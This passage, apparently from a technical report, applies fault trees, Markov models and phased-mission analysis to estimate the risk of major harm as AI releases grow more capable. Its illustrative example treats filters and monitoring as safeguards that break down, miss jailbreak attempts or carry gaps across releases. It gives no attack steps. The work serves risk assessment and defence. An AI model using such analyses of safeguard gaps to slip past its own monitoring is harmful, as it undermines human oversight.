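Several spare gates can share one backup. Junges and colleagues use the example of a motorbike with one spare wheel, which can replace the front wheel or the back wheel but not both. A team of human reviewers might be similar if it had enough people to take over from either of two automated monitors, but not both. Two separate AND gates with the same review team under each would not represent this, because the team could be unavailable without having failed.

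### Functional-dependency gates

A functional-dependency gate has a trigger and a set of dependent events. When the trigger occurs, it forces all the dependent events to occur. The dependent events can also occur on their own, which has no effect on the trigger.

An AI example is a filter and a monitor that use the same base model. Suppose that each fails for its own reasons at a rate of 0.1 a year, and that a fault which disables both appears in the base model at a rate of 0.05 a year. Each safeguard then has a 13.9% chance of failing within a year. Multiplying the two chances, as if the failures were independent, gives a 1.9% chance of losing both. The actual chance is 5.7%, about three times as high, and most of it comes from the fault in the base model.

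Dugan and colleagues used this gate to compare layouts for a computer with 16 processors. The processors formed four groups, each with three active members and a spare, and communicated through four network units. The failure of a network unit disabled the four processors attached to it. One layout put all the spares on the same network unit, and another gave each unit one spare. Spreading out the spares made the computer at least five times as likely to fail during a 10-hour mission. The loss of two network units was enough to disable a group only when the spares were spread out.

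Shared causes also make several things fail at the same instant, and there is no agreed rule for how a priority-AND gate should treat this. Suppose such a gate requires the filter to fail before the monitor, and a fault in the base model disables both at once. Under Dugan and colleagues' rule, the filter has to fail strictly first. Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019), in *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees*, count simultaneous failures as being in the right order. Junges and colleagues found that programs also differ in how a failure spreads through a tree, and that slight differences of interpretation can change the results significantly. An analyst who publishes a dynamic tree should therefore report the program used as well as the failure rates.

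### How software solves dynamic trees

Minimal cut sets don't fully describe a dynamic tree because they leave out the order of failures. Analysts instead use cut sequences, which list failures in an order that causes the top event. For the machine with a spare and a switch, "switch, then main unit" is a cut sequence, but the reverse order isn't.

To calculate a probability, a program can convert the tree into a Markov model, as HARP did. The program starts with a state in which everything works, adds a new state for each failure that could come next, and repeats this from each new state. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, a tree with three basic events becomes a model with 16 states. Counted the same way, ten basic events would need almost ten million states. If order never mattered, 1,024 would be enough, so programs save much work by merging states whose differences don't affect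 the result.

Another way to save work is to stop after a few failures and calculate bounds. When Dugan and colleagues followed the 16-processor computer through only two failures, with all the spares on one network unit, they needed 123 states, but their upper bound was six times their lower bound. Following three failures took 961 states and 27 times as much computing time, and the bounds almost met. This method works well when more than a few failures are unlikely, so it would work less well for safeguards that fail often.

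A program can also split the tree into modules. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022), in *BDDs Strike Back*, convert only the parts with dynamic gates into Markov models. They replace each part with one basic event that has the same probability as the part at every point in time, and solve the resulting static tree by faster methods. On a benchmark set of 124 dynamic trees, this was significantly faster than converting whole trees. The parts have to be independent, so an analyst can't put a filter and a monitor in separate modules if they share a base model.

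Basgöze and colleagues built their method into Storm-dft, a free program that they described in 2022 as the only current tool that efficiently analyses both static and dynamic trees. Two earlier programs, DIFTree and Galileo, had by then been unavailable for more than a decade. Other options include the academic program DFTCalc and the commercial program Windchill FTA.

The remaining approach is simulation. The computer draws random failure times, checks whether the top event happens, and repeats this many times. This avoids storing every possible state, but it takes many runs when the top event is rare. For release 1, with its yearly probability of about 0.001, an analyst would need to simulate about 100,000 years to get a standard error of 10% of the estimate.

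### An application to automated driving

Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019) applied dynamic fault trees to automated cars in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, a study by BMW and RWTH Aachen University. They compared eight designs for the system that perceives the road, plans a path and controls the car. In one design, a fallback system is on cold standby, and a switch activates it if the main system fails. A spare gate represents the fallback, and a priority-AND gate represents the case where the switch fails before the main system.

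The trees had between 57 and 114 basic events, and the Markov models that the program built from them had between 193 and 5,179,105 states. The calculated probability of failure over an operating life of 10,000 hours ranged from 1% to 6%. For the largest model, the program could calculate this probability to within 1% of its value in 12 seconds, using only 206,410 of the states.

The worst result came from a design that ran its normal path and safety path on the same hardware. Its failure probability was 6%, compared with 1% for a design that ran the same two paths on separate hardware. The filter and monitor have the same problem because they share a base model.

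The percentages don't describe any real BMW, because Ghadhab and colleagues assumed the failure rates. They also assumed that the driving functions had no internal faults, so a car whose planning software misjudged the road because of a design error would count as working correctly in their trees. This simplification is reasonable for comparing hardware layouts, but it would remove most of the risk from a fault tree for an advanced AI model.

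A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no dynamic fault tree for an advanced AI system. This may be because the extra gates require more estimates, such as how often monitoring breaks down and how long it stays broken. Jackson and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about the structure of AI catastrophe scenarios and the values of their main parameters. Modeling the order of failures may seem premature while these more basic inputs are in dispute.

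### Constant rates and fixed branches

Dugan and colleagues assumed that each component has a constant failure rate and that nobody repairs the system while it is in use. Constant rates keep the Markov model manageable because a working part's age doesn't affect how soon it is likely to fail, so the program has to record which parts have failed but not when.

A static tree doesn't need this assumption, because its gates use only the probability that each event has happened by a given time. Basgöze and colleagues accept any failure distribution in static trees, but only constant rates in dynamic ones. An analyst who switches to a standard dynamic tree can therefore model the order of failures, but can no longer give a basic event a rising rate. For AI systems whose capabilities keep growing, modeling the rising rate is often more important.

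The hazard rate of the top event can still rise in a dynamic tree, but only up to a limit. In the example of monitoring and repeated attempts, with rates of 1 and 2 a year, the hazard rate starts at zero because monitoring is working. It reaches 0.77 a year after one year and never exceeds 1. It rises because monitoring is increasingly likely to have broken down, while the frequency of attempts stays the same. In any such tree, the hazard rate can't exceed the sum of the rates the analyst entered, but a more capable model changes those rates.

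An unnoticed monitoring failure in release 1 can add much less risk than moving to later releases. Suppose, for illustration, that release 1's monitoring breaks down unnoticed at a rate of 0.1 a year and then misses every attempt. Attempts that would pass the filter and cause major harm if nothing else stopped them arrive at a rate of 0.005 a year. Working monitoring lets through 0.001 a year and stops the other 0.004. A sequence gate, with the breakdown on the left and the attempts that working monitoring would have stopped on the right, adds about 0.0002 to the year's probability of major harm, raising it from 0.0010 to 0.0012. Moving through releases 2 and 3 during the same year raised the probability to 0.0152. Even if monitoring were broken from the first day, release 1 would reach only 0.005.

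Ignoring repair further exaggerates the small effect of breakdowns. If the developer found and fixed each breakdown after two weeks, that effect would shrink to about a thirteenth of its size. Some extensions include repair, but it complicates the gates. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that if the second input to a priority-AND gate occurs, is repaired and occurs again, the usual rule doesn't settle whether the gate should respond.

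Dugan and colleagues did change rates partway through, to represent a spare that fails more often once it is in use. They used a functional-dependency gate to turn off one set of basic events and a sequence gate to turn on another set with different rates. An analyst could treat a new release the same way, so that its arrival turns off the old release's events and turns on the new one's. But the release would have to arrive at a random time, at a constant rate, rather than on a planned date. The analyst would also have to draw the events for every future release in advance, so the tree would still omit any kind of harm that nobody had foreseen.

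### Trees with other failure distributions

Some extensions drop the assumption of constant rates. In *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions*, Monti, D'Argenio and Budde (2019) give each component a clock set to a random time drawn from any continuous distribution. The component fails when its clock runs out. Because the system's state includes the time left on every clock, they use simulation rather than an ordinary Markov model.

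Budde and colleagues use importance splitting to reduce the number of runs. When a simulated system gets closer to failure, the program makes several copies of it, continues each one separately, and gives each a smaller weight in the final count. In release 1, it might make copies whenever an attempt passed the filter. The result is still an estimate with a confidence interval. Their method doesn't allow a component under a spare gate to be a dependent event in a functional-dependency gate, so an analyst couldn't directly represent a monitor that has a backup and also relies on a shared base model.

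Alternatively, an analyst can keep the Markov model and divide a basic event into stages, each with a constant rate. A component that must pass through three stages before it fails has a rising hazard rate, and with enough stages an analyst can approximate almost any distribution. FaultTree+, one of the commercial programs that Ruijters and Stoelinga review, allows this. But the extra stages make the model larger. If ten components each have three working stages instead of one, and the order of failures doesn't need to be recorded, the number of states grows from 1,024 to more than a million.

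A new release can raise several rates at once, and neither approach accounts for this automatically. A distribution with a rising hazard rate normally describes one component wearing out independently of the others. This works if the analyst knows when each release will appear and can include the dates in every distribution. If the dates are uncertain, a delay to one release postpones the increase in every rate it affects, and drawing the failure times independently loses that connection. In a simulation, the analyst can preserve it by drawing the release dates first in each run and using them for every basic event.

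## How do Markov models handle failure rates that rise?

A Markov model can raise several failure rates together on a date that nobody knows in advance. The system's state includes which AI release is in use, so a change of release changes every failure rate that depends on it.

### States and rates

A system in a Markov model is always in exactly one of a list of states. It moves between them at rates that depend only on its current state and, in some versions, the date.

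Suppose that a developer has two safeguards. Each breaks down at a rate λ, independently of the other, and a repair team fixes a broken one at a rate μ. The top event is that both are broken at once. Because the safeguards have the same rates, the analyst only needs to track how many are working, which gives three states. The rate matrix Q has a row for each state the system can leave and a column for each state it can enter:

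| From | To 2 working | To 1 working | To 0 working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 working | −2λ | 2λ | 0 |
| 1 working | μ | −(λ + μ) | λ |
| 0 working | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row contains 2λ because either safeguard can break. Each negative entry is minus the total rate of leaving that row's state, so every row adds up to zero. The last row is all zeros because the analysis stops once both safeguards are broken. Engineers call a state with no way out an absorbing state.

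Let P be a row of three numbers, the probabilities of being in each state at time t. They change according to

dP/dt = PQ,

which is shorthand for one equation per state:

- dP₂/dt = −2λP₂ + μP₁
- dP₁/dt = 2λP₂ − (λ + μ)P₁
- dP₀/dt = λP₁

Each equation adds the probability flowing into a state and subtracts the probability flowing out. With illustrative rates of one breakdown a year for each safeguard and 26 repairs a year (an average repair time of two weeks), two safeguards that both start out working have a 6.5% chance of being down at the same time within a year. Without repair, the chance would be 40%. Adding repair to a Markov model takes only one more rate, whereas it is awkward to add to the gates of a dynamic fault tree.

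*An Introduction to Markov Modeling*, a 1998 NASA tutorial by Boyd, uses the same three states for a pair of processors, but adds a chance that the computer fails to isolate a faulty processor and stops at once. The equivalent for safeguards is a breakdown that also disables the other safeguard. If one breakdown in ten does this, the rate from "2 working" to "1 working" falls from 2 to 1.8, and a new rate of 0.2 leads directly to "0 working". The yearly chance of losing both rises from 6.5% to 22%. Faster repair would do little to reduce it, because most of the risk now comes from breakdowns that leave no time for repair.

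The model is simple because it has no memory, so a repaired safeguard counts as good as new, however often it has broken before. Boyd warns that this is often unrealistic. It may well be unrealistic for a filter that a developer has just patched against a jailbreak, because the attackers keep what they learned from breaking it. The analyst can add a state for "working, but attackers know more" with a higher breakdown rate, but this makes the model larger.

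### Rates that depend on the date or on waiting time

Boyd calls a Markov model homogeneous when every rate is constant. In such a model, the hazard rate for leaving a state is the same on the first day as on the hundredth.

In a non-homogeneous model, the rates depend on the date. The matrix becomes Q(t) and the equation becomes dP/dt = PQ(t), which a computer solves in small time steps. The earlier calculation for three releases at four-month intervals is a small model of this type, with two states, "no major harm yet" and "major harm", and one rate between them that jumps on dates known in advance.

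A semi-Markov model instead lets a rate depend on how long the system has been in its present state. This suits a repair that nearly always takes between ten and twenty days. With a constant repair rate, many repairs would take only a day or two and a few would take months. A semi-Markov model also suits the time between AI releases, since a developer is unlikely to replace a release the day after launching it.

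Boyd describes one type as using a global clock, which starts with the mission, and the other as using a local clock, which restarts at each change of state. Each type can model some systems that the other can't, and a system that needs both clocks usually has to be simulated. One of Boyd's examples is a computer whose processors become more likely to fail with age and whose spares are switched off until needed. The original processors age from the start of the mission, but a spare ages only from the moment it comes into use. An AI system could easily need both clocks too, if the timing of the next release depends on the time since the last one while attackers improve over calendar time.

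### Making the capability level part of the state

There is a way to model rising risk without making any rate depend on time. Suppose now that releases in the running example arrive at random, at an average rate of three a year, and that release 3 is the last. The states are the release in use and major harm:

| From | To release 1 | To release 2 | To release 3 | To major harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
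| Release 1 | −3.001 | 3 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Release 2 | 0 | −3.005 | 3 | 0.005 |
| Release 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Major harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column contains the rates from the three fault trees, so the Markov model adds to the trees rather than replacing them. The matrix is constant over time, but the hazard rate for major harm rises from 0.001 a year at the start to 0.033 at the end of the first year, because release 3 becomes more and more likely to be the one in use. The hazard rate can never exceed release 3's own rate of 0.04, so an analyst who expects risk to keep growing has to add further releases and estimate a rate for each.

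Major harm is rare enough to ignore when working out how long each release is in use. Release 1 is still in use at time t with probability e^(−3t), and release 2 is in use with probability 3te^(−3t). Integrating these probabilities over the year gives the expected share of the year for each release, which is (1 − e^(−3))/3, or 0.317, for release 1 and (1 − 4e^(−3))/3, or 0.267, for release 2. Release 3 is in use for the remaining 0.416.

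| Illustrative result for the first year | Fixed schedule | Random releases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the year on release 1 | 0.333 | 0.317 |
| Share on release 2 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| Share on release 3 | 0.333 | 0.416 |
| Expected cumulative hazard | 0.0153 | 0.0183 |
| Probability of major harm | 1.52% | 1.81% |

The risk is about a fifth higher with random releases, although release 3 arrives after eight months on average in both cases. This is because an early arrival can add more time in use than an equally late one removes. If release 3 arrives six months early, people use it for ten months of the year instead of four, but if it arrives six months late, they lose only those four months, because its time in use can't fall below zero. On average, random timing adds a month of release 3 use to the year.

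So the difference comes mostly from stopping the calculation after a year. Over two years, release 3 almost always arrives in time, and both schedules give a risk of about 5.4%.

The 1.81% average also combines very different years. There is a 20% chance that release 3 doesn't arrive, and the risk in such a year is below 0.5%. If releases 2 and 3 both arrived within days, the risk would be close to 3.9%. A developer that controls its release dates can influence which kind of year it has, but the average doesn't show this.

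A constant release rate exaggerates the randomness of release times, because it makes a new release as likely one day after the last as six months after. The analyst can make the waits more regular without a semi-Markov model by dividing each wait into two stages, each ending at a rate of six a year. The average wait is still four months, but very short and very long waits become less common. The model now has six states instead of four, and the risk falls to 1.65%. With more stages, the risk would approach the 1.52% of the fixed schedule.

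These refinements affect the risk less than the harm rates do. Halving release 3's rate of 0.04 would cut the risk with random releases from 1.81% to 1.0%, a bigger change than any of the timing assumptions produced. An analyst with limited time should work on estimating that rate before refining the distribution of release dates.

### The number of states and the evidence they need

A realistic model would track safeguards and releases together. With k capability levels and n components that are each either working or broken, it would have up to k·2ⁿ states, plus one for major harm. Excluding the major-harm state, three levels and two components give 12 states, three levels and ten components give 3,072, and five levels and 20 components give more than five million.

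Boyd considers drawing a model by hand practical only up to about 50 states. Four components and three capability levels give 48 states. Larger models need a program that generates the states from a fault tree or some other description, and someone then has to check that the generated model is correct.

Merging states helps when components are interchangeable. Three identical components have eight combinations of working and failed, but the model needs only four states if all that matters is how many work. A filter and a monitor are rarely interchangeable, since a request that passes one still has to pass the other, and each has its own miss rate.

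Very different rates cause another difficulty. A crashed filter might restart in seconds, while releases are months apart. Boyd explains that such differences, which engineers call stiffness, make the equations hard to solve accurately. One remedy is to analyse the fast part separately and enter the result as a probability. The fault tree for release 1 does something similar, because it gives the filter a 10% chance of missing an attempt and leaves out how the filter checks a request.

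Computers can handle large models, but adding states doesn't add evidence. If the filter and the monitoring in the running example can also break down, each release needs an attempt rate, two miss rates, a chance of causing harm, two breakdown rates and two repair rates. That makes 24 numbers for three releases, plus two for the waits between releases. The developer could measure many of these numbers for the release now in use but none for releases that don't exist yet, so most of the model would rest on forecasts or expert judgement.

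So it makes sense to add a state only when it changes the answer. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a small computer whose failures can happen in any order, where the fault tree gives the same results as the Markov model and is simpler. In the running example, an analyst can get almost the same answer as the full model by multiplying each release's rate by its expected share of the year and adding the results, which gives 0.0183 instead of 0.0181.

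### Fitting a trend to failure counts

All of these models derive a failure rate from its causes. The alternative is to count failures as they happen and fit a curve to the counts, without modeling their causes.

The usual tool is the non-homogeneous Poisson process. Failures occur one at a time, at a rate m(t) that depends on the date, and the number in one period doesn't affect the number in the next. If M(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−M(t)). This is the same formula as before, with M(t) as the cumulative hazard.

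Engineers developed these models for testing new equipment, where each failure leads to a fix and failures should become rarer. In the Duane method, they plot the number of failures per hour of testing so far against the hours of testing, with both scales logarithmic, and look for a straight line. A straight line means that

M(t) = at^b, and therefore m(t) = abt^(b−1).

The failure rate falls if b is below 1, stays constant if b equals 1, and rises if b is above 1. The Crow-AMSAA model treats the same curve as the average of a Poisson process, so the analyst can calculate confidence intervals as well as draw a line. JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a page in a statistics program's manual, cites a 1981 US military handbook for the method.

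Estimating b takes a fair number of failures. *NHPP power law*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, lists 13 simulated failure times generated with b = 0.4. Fitting the curve to them by maximum likelihood gives 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.67. An analyst could be confident that the equipment was improving, but not about how fast.

At release 3's rate of 0.04 a year, it would take 325 years on average to observe 13 cases of major harm. NIST estimates the average time between failures at the end of a test as T/(rb), where T is the length of the test and r is the number of failures. With no cases, the method fails because the formula divides by zero.

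If no major harm occurs in a year, the analyst can say with 95% confidence only that the cumulative hazard was below 3, which is about 200 times the 0.0153 calculated on the fixed schedule. The chance of a year without major harm is about 98% if the fault tree is right and about 86% if the true hazard is ten times higher, so one such year is weak evidence for distinguishing the two cases.

Even perfect data on past releases would not be enough to predict the risk from a new one. Suppose an analyst knew the exact expected number of cases of major harm in the running example, which is 0.00033 after four months and 0.002 after eight. Fitting the curve at^b to those two points and extending it gives 0.0057 for the full year. A common alternative with a rate that grows by a constant percentage gives 0.0103. The correct figure is 0.0153. Both curves are too low because the data from releases 1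 and 2 can't be used to predict how much more dangerous release 3 will be. According to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, the AMSAA model assumes a non-homogeneous Poisson process within one test phase. A new AI release would often be a reason to start a new phase, with no failures yet to count.

### Precursors

When accidents are rare, engineers can count precursors, which are less serious events that might have led to an accident. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) does this for driverless cars. It fits a non-homogeneous Poisson process to disengagements, which occur when the system or the backup driver determines that the driver needs to take over, and adjusts for the changing number of miles driven. Disengagements are frequent enough to show a trend, but they are only a proxy for reliability, because a car that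 hands over control promptly may be safer than one that continues and makes a mistake.

AI in general has no obvious equivalent to miles driven. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest task-hours or tool calls, but note that published incidents rarely come with any such measure of use. Without one, an analyst can count failures but can't calculate their rate. They also point out that failures of AI systems tend to cluster, which a Poisson process doesn't allow for. The universal jailbreak described earlier, which lets through either all five of a year's attempts or none, is an extreme case. The average number that pass the filter is the same as with independent attempts, but the variance is five times as large, so confidence intervals based on a Poisson process would be too narrow.

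The counts may be unreliable too. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rise in reported incidents can result from more danger per use, more use, or more reporting. The paper examines 75 driverless-car incidents from a public database covering July 2014 to February 2025. No incident occurred in 57% of the months, and reports lagged events by an average of 170 days.

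To look for changes in risk, they fitted a hidden Markov model, in which the analyst infers an unobserved state from the data. Its six states correspond roughly to phases such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". They concluded that the model was inadequate for determining the phase by itself, and that experts should decide with its help. The technology they studied had mandatory collision reports and known mileage. The method would probably work less well for AI misuse, which has no equivalent of either.

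Precursors have a further weakness when capabilities rise, because the share of them that leads to harm changes. In the running example, a natural precursor is an attempt that gets past both the filter and the monitoring. There are 0.1 of these a year for release 1, 0.1 for release 2 and 0.2 for release 3. An analyst counting them would see no change when the risk rose fivefold, and then a doubling when it rose eightfold. Most of the increase in risk comes from what an attacker can do with the model after getting past the safeguards, which the count doesn't measure.

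Trend models are more useful for the inputs to the tree than for the top event. On the fixed schedule, the filter would block 11 serious attempts during the year, nearly as many as the 13 failures in NIST's example. If the developer can recognise those attempts in its records, it can estimate at least roughly how fast they are becoming more frequent, which would give the rate of the initiating event. The developer would still need capability evaluations to estimate the chance that an unblocked attempt causes major harm.

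## Can successive model releases be analysed as phases of one mission?

An AI system can change a great deal on the day of a release and much less between releases. The demands on a spacecraft's equipment also change at definite moments, such as when it moves from launch to orbit. Aerospace engineers divide such a mission into phases and give each phase its own fault tree. A phased-mission model combines the trees and tracks which parts have already failed, because a part that fails during launch may still be broken in orbit.

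Esary and Ziehms (1975), in *Reliability Analysis of Phased Missions*, worked out a general way to do this and illustrate it with a fire at a chemical factory. To evacuate the building, the firefighters need either their multipurpose engine or both a light truck and the factory's sprinklers. To contain the fire, they need the factory's special apparatus for chemical fires, a water supply and one of the two vehicles. If the special apparatus breaks during the evacuation, the failure has no effect until the containment phase begins.

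An AI release can be treated as a phase in the same way. The earlier calculation for releases 1, 2 and 3 already used a separate tree for each release and added up the cumulative hazards. That was correct because each filter miss affected only one attempt. When faults last from one release to the next, analysing the releases separately and adding their hazards can give the wrong answer.

### An example in which the gate changes

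Suppose a filter and a monitoring system each fail at a rate of 0.1 a year, and nobody notices or repairs the failures. The developer offers a weaker model for half a year, then replaces it with a stronger one for another half-year. The weaker model causes major harm only if both safeguards have failed (an AND gate), while the stronger one causes it if either has failed (an OR gate).

A rise in capability could change the gate in this way. With the weaker model, an attacker might need a long series of exchanges, so monitoring could still get the account closed in time if the filter had failed. The stronger model might do the whole job in one answer, too quickly for monitoring to stop it. If monitoring had failed instead, the attacker might split the job into harmless-looking requests that pass the filter, and only a strong model could turn those requests into something dangerous.

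An analyst who treats the two phases as separate would calculate as follows:

1. Each safeguard has a 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.88%, chance of failing within half a year.
2. In the first phase, both fail with probability 0.0488², or 0.24%.
3. In the second phase, at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0488)², or 9.52%.
4. The chance of getting through both phases is 0.9976 × 0.9048, or 0.9027, so the risk for the year is 9.7%.

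Step 3 wrongly assumes that both safeguards are working when the stronger model arrives. If one failed in the first half-year, it is still broken. To avoid harm, both safeguards have to work for the whole year. Each does so with probability e^(−0.1), or 0.9048, and both do with probability 0.8187. The correct risk is 18.1%, nearly twice as high.

| When the harm occurs | What has happened | Illustrative probability |
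|---|---|---|
| First half-year | Both safeguards fail | 0.24% |
| Day of the new release | One safeguard has already failed | 9.28% |
| Second half-year | Both work on release day, then at least one fails | 8.61% |
| Whole year | Any of these | 18.1% |

About half of the risk falls on a single day. The example assumes that attackers are always ready. With ten serious attempts a year, as in release 2, the harm would come about five weeks later on average. In *Phased-Mission System Analysis Using Boolean Algebraic Methods*, Somani and Trivedi (1993) call combinations of faults "latent failures" if they are harmless in one phase but cause a failure as soon as the next one begins.

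The order of the phases also affects the risk. If the stronger model came first, the risk would be 9.7% and the separate calculation would be exactly right, because getting through the first phase without harm would mean that both safeguards still worked. Somani and Trivedi found a larger effect in a system with three components. One phase lasts an hour and needs all three components, one lasts 10 hours and is less strict, and one lasts 100 hours and needs only one component. The system fails 0.13% of the time when the strictest phase comes first and 3.3% of the time, about 25 times as often, when it comes last, which is the order that rising capabilities tend to produce.

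### Checking the safeguards before a release

Reliability engineers have disagreed about whether phases can be analysed separately. In *Reliability analysis of phased-mission systems*, Alam, Song and colleagues (2006) proposed a method for doing so, provided that failed components are repaired so that the system is working when each phase begins. Murphy, Carter and Malerich (2007), in *Reliability analysis of phased-mission systems*, presented at the same conference series, said that the 2006 paper contained "grave errors" and ignored what had happened in earlier phases.

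An AI developer can try to meet the condition in the 2006 paper by testing both safeguards just before launching the stronger model and repairing any that have failed. The risk in the example is then 9.7%. This check lowers the risk by 8.4 percentage points, but it doesn't make the safeguards more reliable afterwards.

If the check finds only 80% of broken safeguards, though, the risk is 11.4%. A test that only confirms that monitoring is switched on could easily miss a gap in what the monitoring covers, so an analyst shouldn't assume that every release starts with working safeguards just because the developer has a checklist.

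### Solving larger missions

A mission with two safeguards and two phases can be analysed in a few lines. For larger missions, Esary and Ziehms turn all the phases into one ordinary fault tree. They replace "the filter is broken in phase 2" with an OR gate whose inputs are "the filter failed in phase 1" and "the filter survived phase 1 and failed in phase 2". They then join the trees for all the phases under another OR gate, because the mission fails if any phase fails.

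In the example this gives four basic events, two for each safeguard, each with a probability of 4.88%. Any one of them is enough to cause harm by the end of the year, so the chance of no harm is (1 − 0.0488)⁴, or 0.8187, as before. The disadvantage is size, since ten safeguards and six releases could need 60 basic events.

Esary and Ziehms also explain a shortcut from the 1960s called cut cancellation. An analyst can delete a minimal cut set from an earlier phase if it contains a minimal cut set from a later one. Here the first phase has one cut set, the filter and monitoring together. It contains the filter alone, which is a cut set in the second phase, so the first phase can be deleted. If a stronger model never makes a combination of faults safer, every phase before the last can be deleted in any series of releases, and the last tree is enough to find the total risk.

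A developer may need the risk of each phase rather than that total. Vyzaite (2007), in *Phased Mission Analysis Using the Cause-Consequence Diagram Method*, notes that cut cancellation makes these separate risks impossible to calculate. In the example, the analyst would get 18.1% without learning that the risk before the new release is only 0.24%, which is the most useful fact for someone deciding whether to launch it.

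When an exact answer would take too long to compute, the separate calculation gives a lower bound on the risk, as Esary and Ziehms prove for independent components without repair. They get an upper bound by using each component's chance of having failed at any time since the start of the mission and multiplying the phases' success probabilities as if the phases were independent. In the example, the bounds are 9.7% and 18.3%, and the true value is close to the upper one.

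Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend that the analyst draw the fault tree for each phase without considering the other phases, and include earlier failures only when calculating the probabilities. Their example is the space shuttle, with separate trees for ascent, orbit and entry.

One of their rules is that an analyst who solves the tree again for each interval counts a cut set only if at least one of its events happens in that interval. This works while the gates stay the same. In the example the gates change, and the rule would give a risk of only about 9.3%, because it leaves out the case where a filter that failed in the first half-year causes harm in the second without anything else failing.

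Later methods mostly save computing time. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions, each about one component, that ends once the answers settle whether the system has failed. *A BDD-based algorithm for reliability analysis of phased-mission systems* (Zang, Sun and Trivedi, 1999) adapted it to missions with several phases. In the example, the program could first check whether the filter has failed by the end of the year. If it has, harm has occurred. If it hasn't, it must also have worked in the first half-year, so the program can go straight to monitoring, and two questions replace the four basic events. Xing and Amari explain in *Reliability of Phased-mission Systems* that this is why starting with the latest phase usually works better.

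Markov models can also include repair. Without repair, the example has a 90.5% chance of being in the state "both working" after the first half-year and a 9.3% chance of being in "one failed". When the stronger model arrives, the analyst moves the 9.3% to "major harm", changes the rates, and continues the calculation. If the developer took a month on average to find and repair a broken safeguard, only 1.6% would be in "one failed" on release day, and the risk for the year would fall from 18.1% to 11.0%.

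The number of states can become a problem, as in any Markov model. Wang and Trivedi (2007), in *Reliability analysis of phased-mission system with independent component repairs*, reduce it by giving each component its own small Markov model and combining the components in a decision diagram. Xing and Amari describe a method that splits the components into groups that stay independent throughout the mission, and uses Markov models only for the groups in which the order of failures matters. In their example with eight components and three phases, the largest Markov model has 16 states instead of about 256.

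Failure rates don't have to be constant, either. The method in *Reliability analysis of general phased mission systems with a new survival signature* (Huang, Aslett and Coolen, 2018) allows any distribution of component lifetimes, and components that are used in only some phases. An analyst could use it to model a filter that attackers gradually learn to evade, or a safeguard that the developer uses for only some releases.

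### Which faults carry over to the next release?

A spacecraft carries a broken valve into the next phase of its mission, but a new AI release may come with a new filter. The analyst therefore has to decide for each fault whether it would persist in the new release.

| Fault | Does it carry over? | What a stronger release changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed gap in monitoring | Yes, if the new release uses the same monitoring | The same gap lets through more dangerous attempts |
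| Stolen copy of a model | Yes, permanently | Nothing about the copy, which is no more capable than before |
| Intruder in the developer's network | Yes, until somebody finds and removes them | The intruder may be able to steal the stronger model too |
| Known jailbreak | Only if it also works on the new release | A success is more likely to cause major harm |
| Fault in a filter that the developer replaces | No | The new filter may have faults of its own |

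The monitoring gap fits the method best. In the earlier calculation, unnoticed breakdowns of monitoring at a rate of 0.1 a year added only 0.02 percentage points to the risk from release 1. When releases 1, 2 and 3 follow one another at four-month intervals, the risk without breakdowns is 1.52%. Unnoticed breakdowns at the same rate raise it to 1.62% if the developer restores monitoring at every release, and to 1.96% if breakdowns carry over from one release to the next.

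About three quarters of the added risk in the last case comes from breakdowns that began under release 1 or 2 and persisted into release 3. A gap that opens in February does little damage at first, but by September there are four times as many attempts, and each one that gets through is 20 times as likely to cause major harm.

Stolen weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) need different treatment. Suppose a thief makes one serious attempt a year with a stolen copy of release 1. As with the equivalent open-weight model, the rate of major harm is 0.01 a year. It stays at 0.01 when release 3 comes out, unless the thief finds a way to improve the copy. But if the thief still has access to the network and takes release 3 as well, the rate rises to 0.2. The theft and the access should be separate basic events, because the developer can end the access but can't undo the theft.

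### Phases that nobody can list in advance

Before a launch, engineers know that orbit will follow ascent, and they know what the spacecraft must do in orbit because they designed it for that. An AI developer finds out much of what a model can do only after training it, so the analyst may not know whether the fault tree for the next release will need an AND gate, an OR gate or a new branch.

Some methods allow more than one possible next phase. *Reliability modeling of multi-state phased mission systems with random phase durations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares 20 earlier methods, only two of which let the sequence of phases change. In the paper's own method, the next phase depends on how well the previous one went. For example, a satellite that fails to adjust its position may try again if it has enough fuel and working parts. Xing and Amari describe another method, by Mura and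 Bondavalli, in which the next phase can also be random, with given probabilities.

An analyst could use random choice to model uncertainty about a capability threshold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model released halfway through the year needs only one failed safeguard to cause harm, and a 50% chance that it still needs two. The risk is 18.1% in the first case and 0.9% in the second, which averages to 9.5%. A capability evaluation that distinguished the two cases before the release would be very useful.

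All of these methods still need a list of every phase that might come next, with a fault tree for each. One of Li and colleagues' examples has six phases and five routes to success. An analyst can reasonably list a few possibilities for the next AI release, but the list becomes guesswork after two or three releases.

### Phases of uncertain length

Uncertain phase lengths are easier to deal with, although only two of the 20 methods that Li and colleagues compare allow them. The previous section used a Markov model for random release dates. A further difficulty here is that safeguard failures become correlated, even when the safeguards have nothing else in common, because a long phase gives every safeguard more time to fail.

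Somani and Trivedi's approach leaves out this link. They average each component's chance of failure over the possible phase lengths, then enter the averages in the fault tree as if the components were independent. Suppose the first phase of the example ends at a constant rate of two a year, so that it still lasts half a year on average. Each safeguard then has a 4.76% chance of failing before the phase ends. Squaring this gives a 0.23% chance of losing both, but the correct figure is 0.43%, because most double failures happen when the phase is unusually long.

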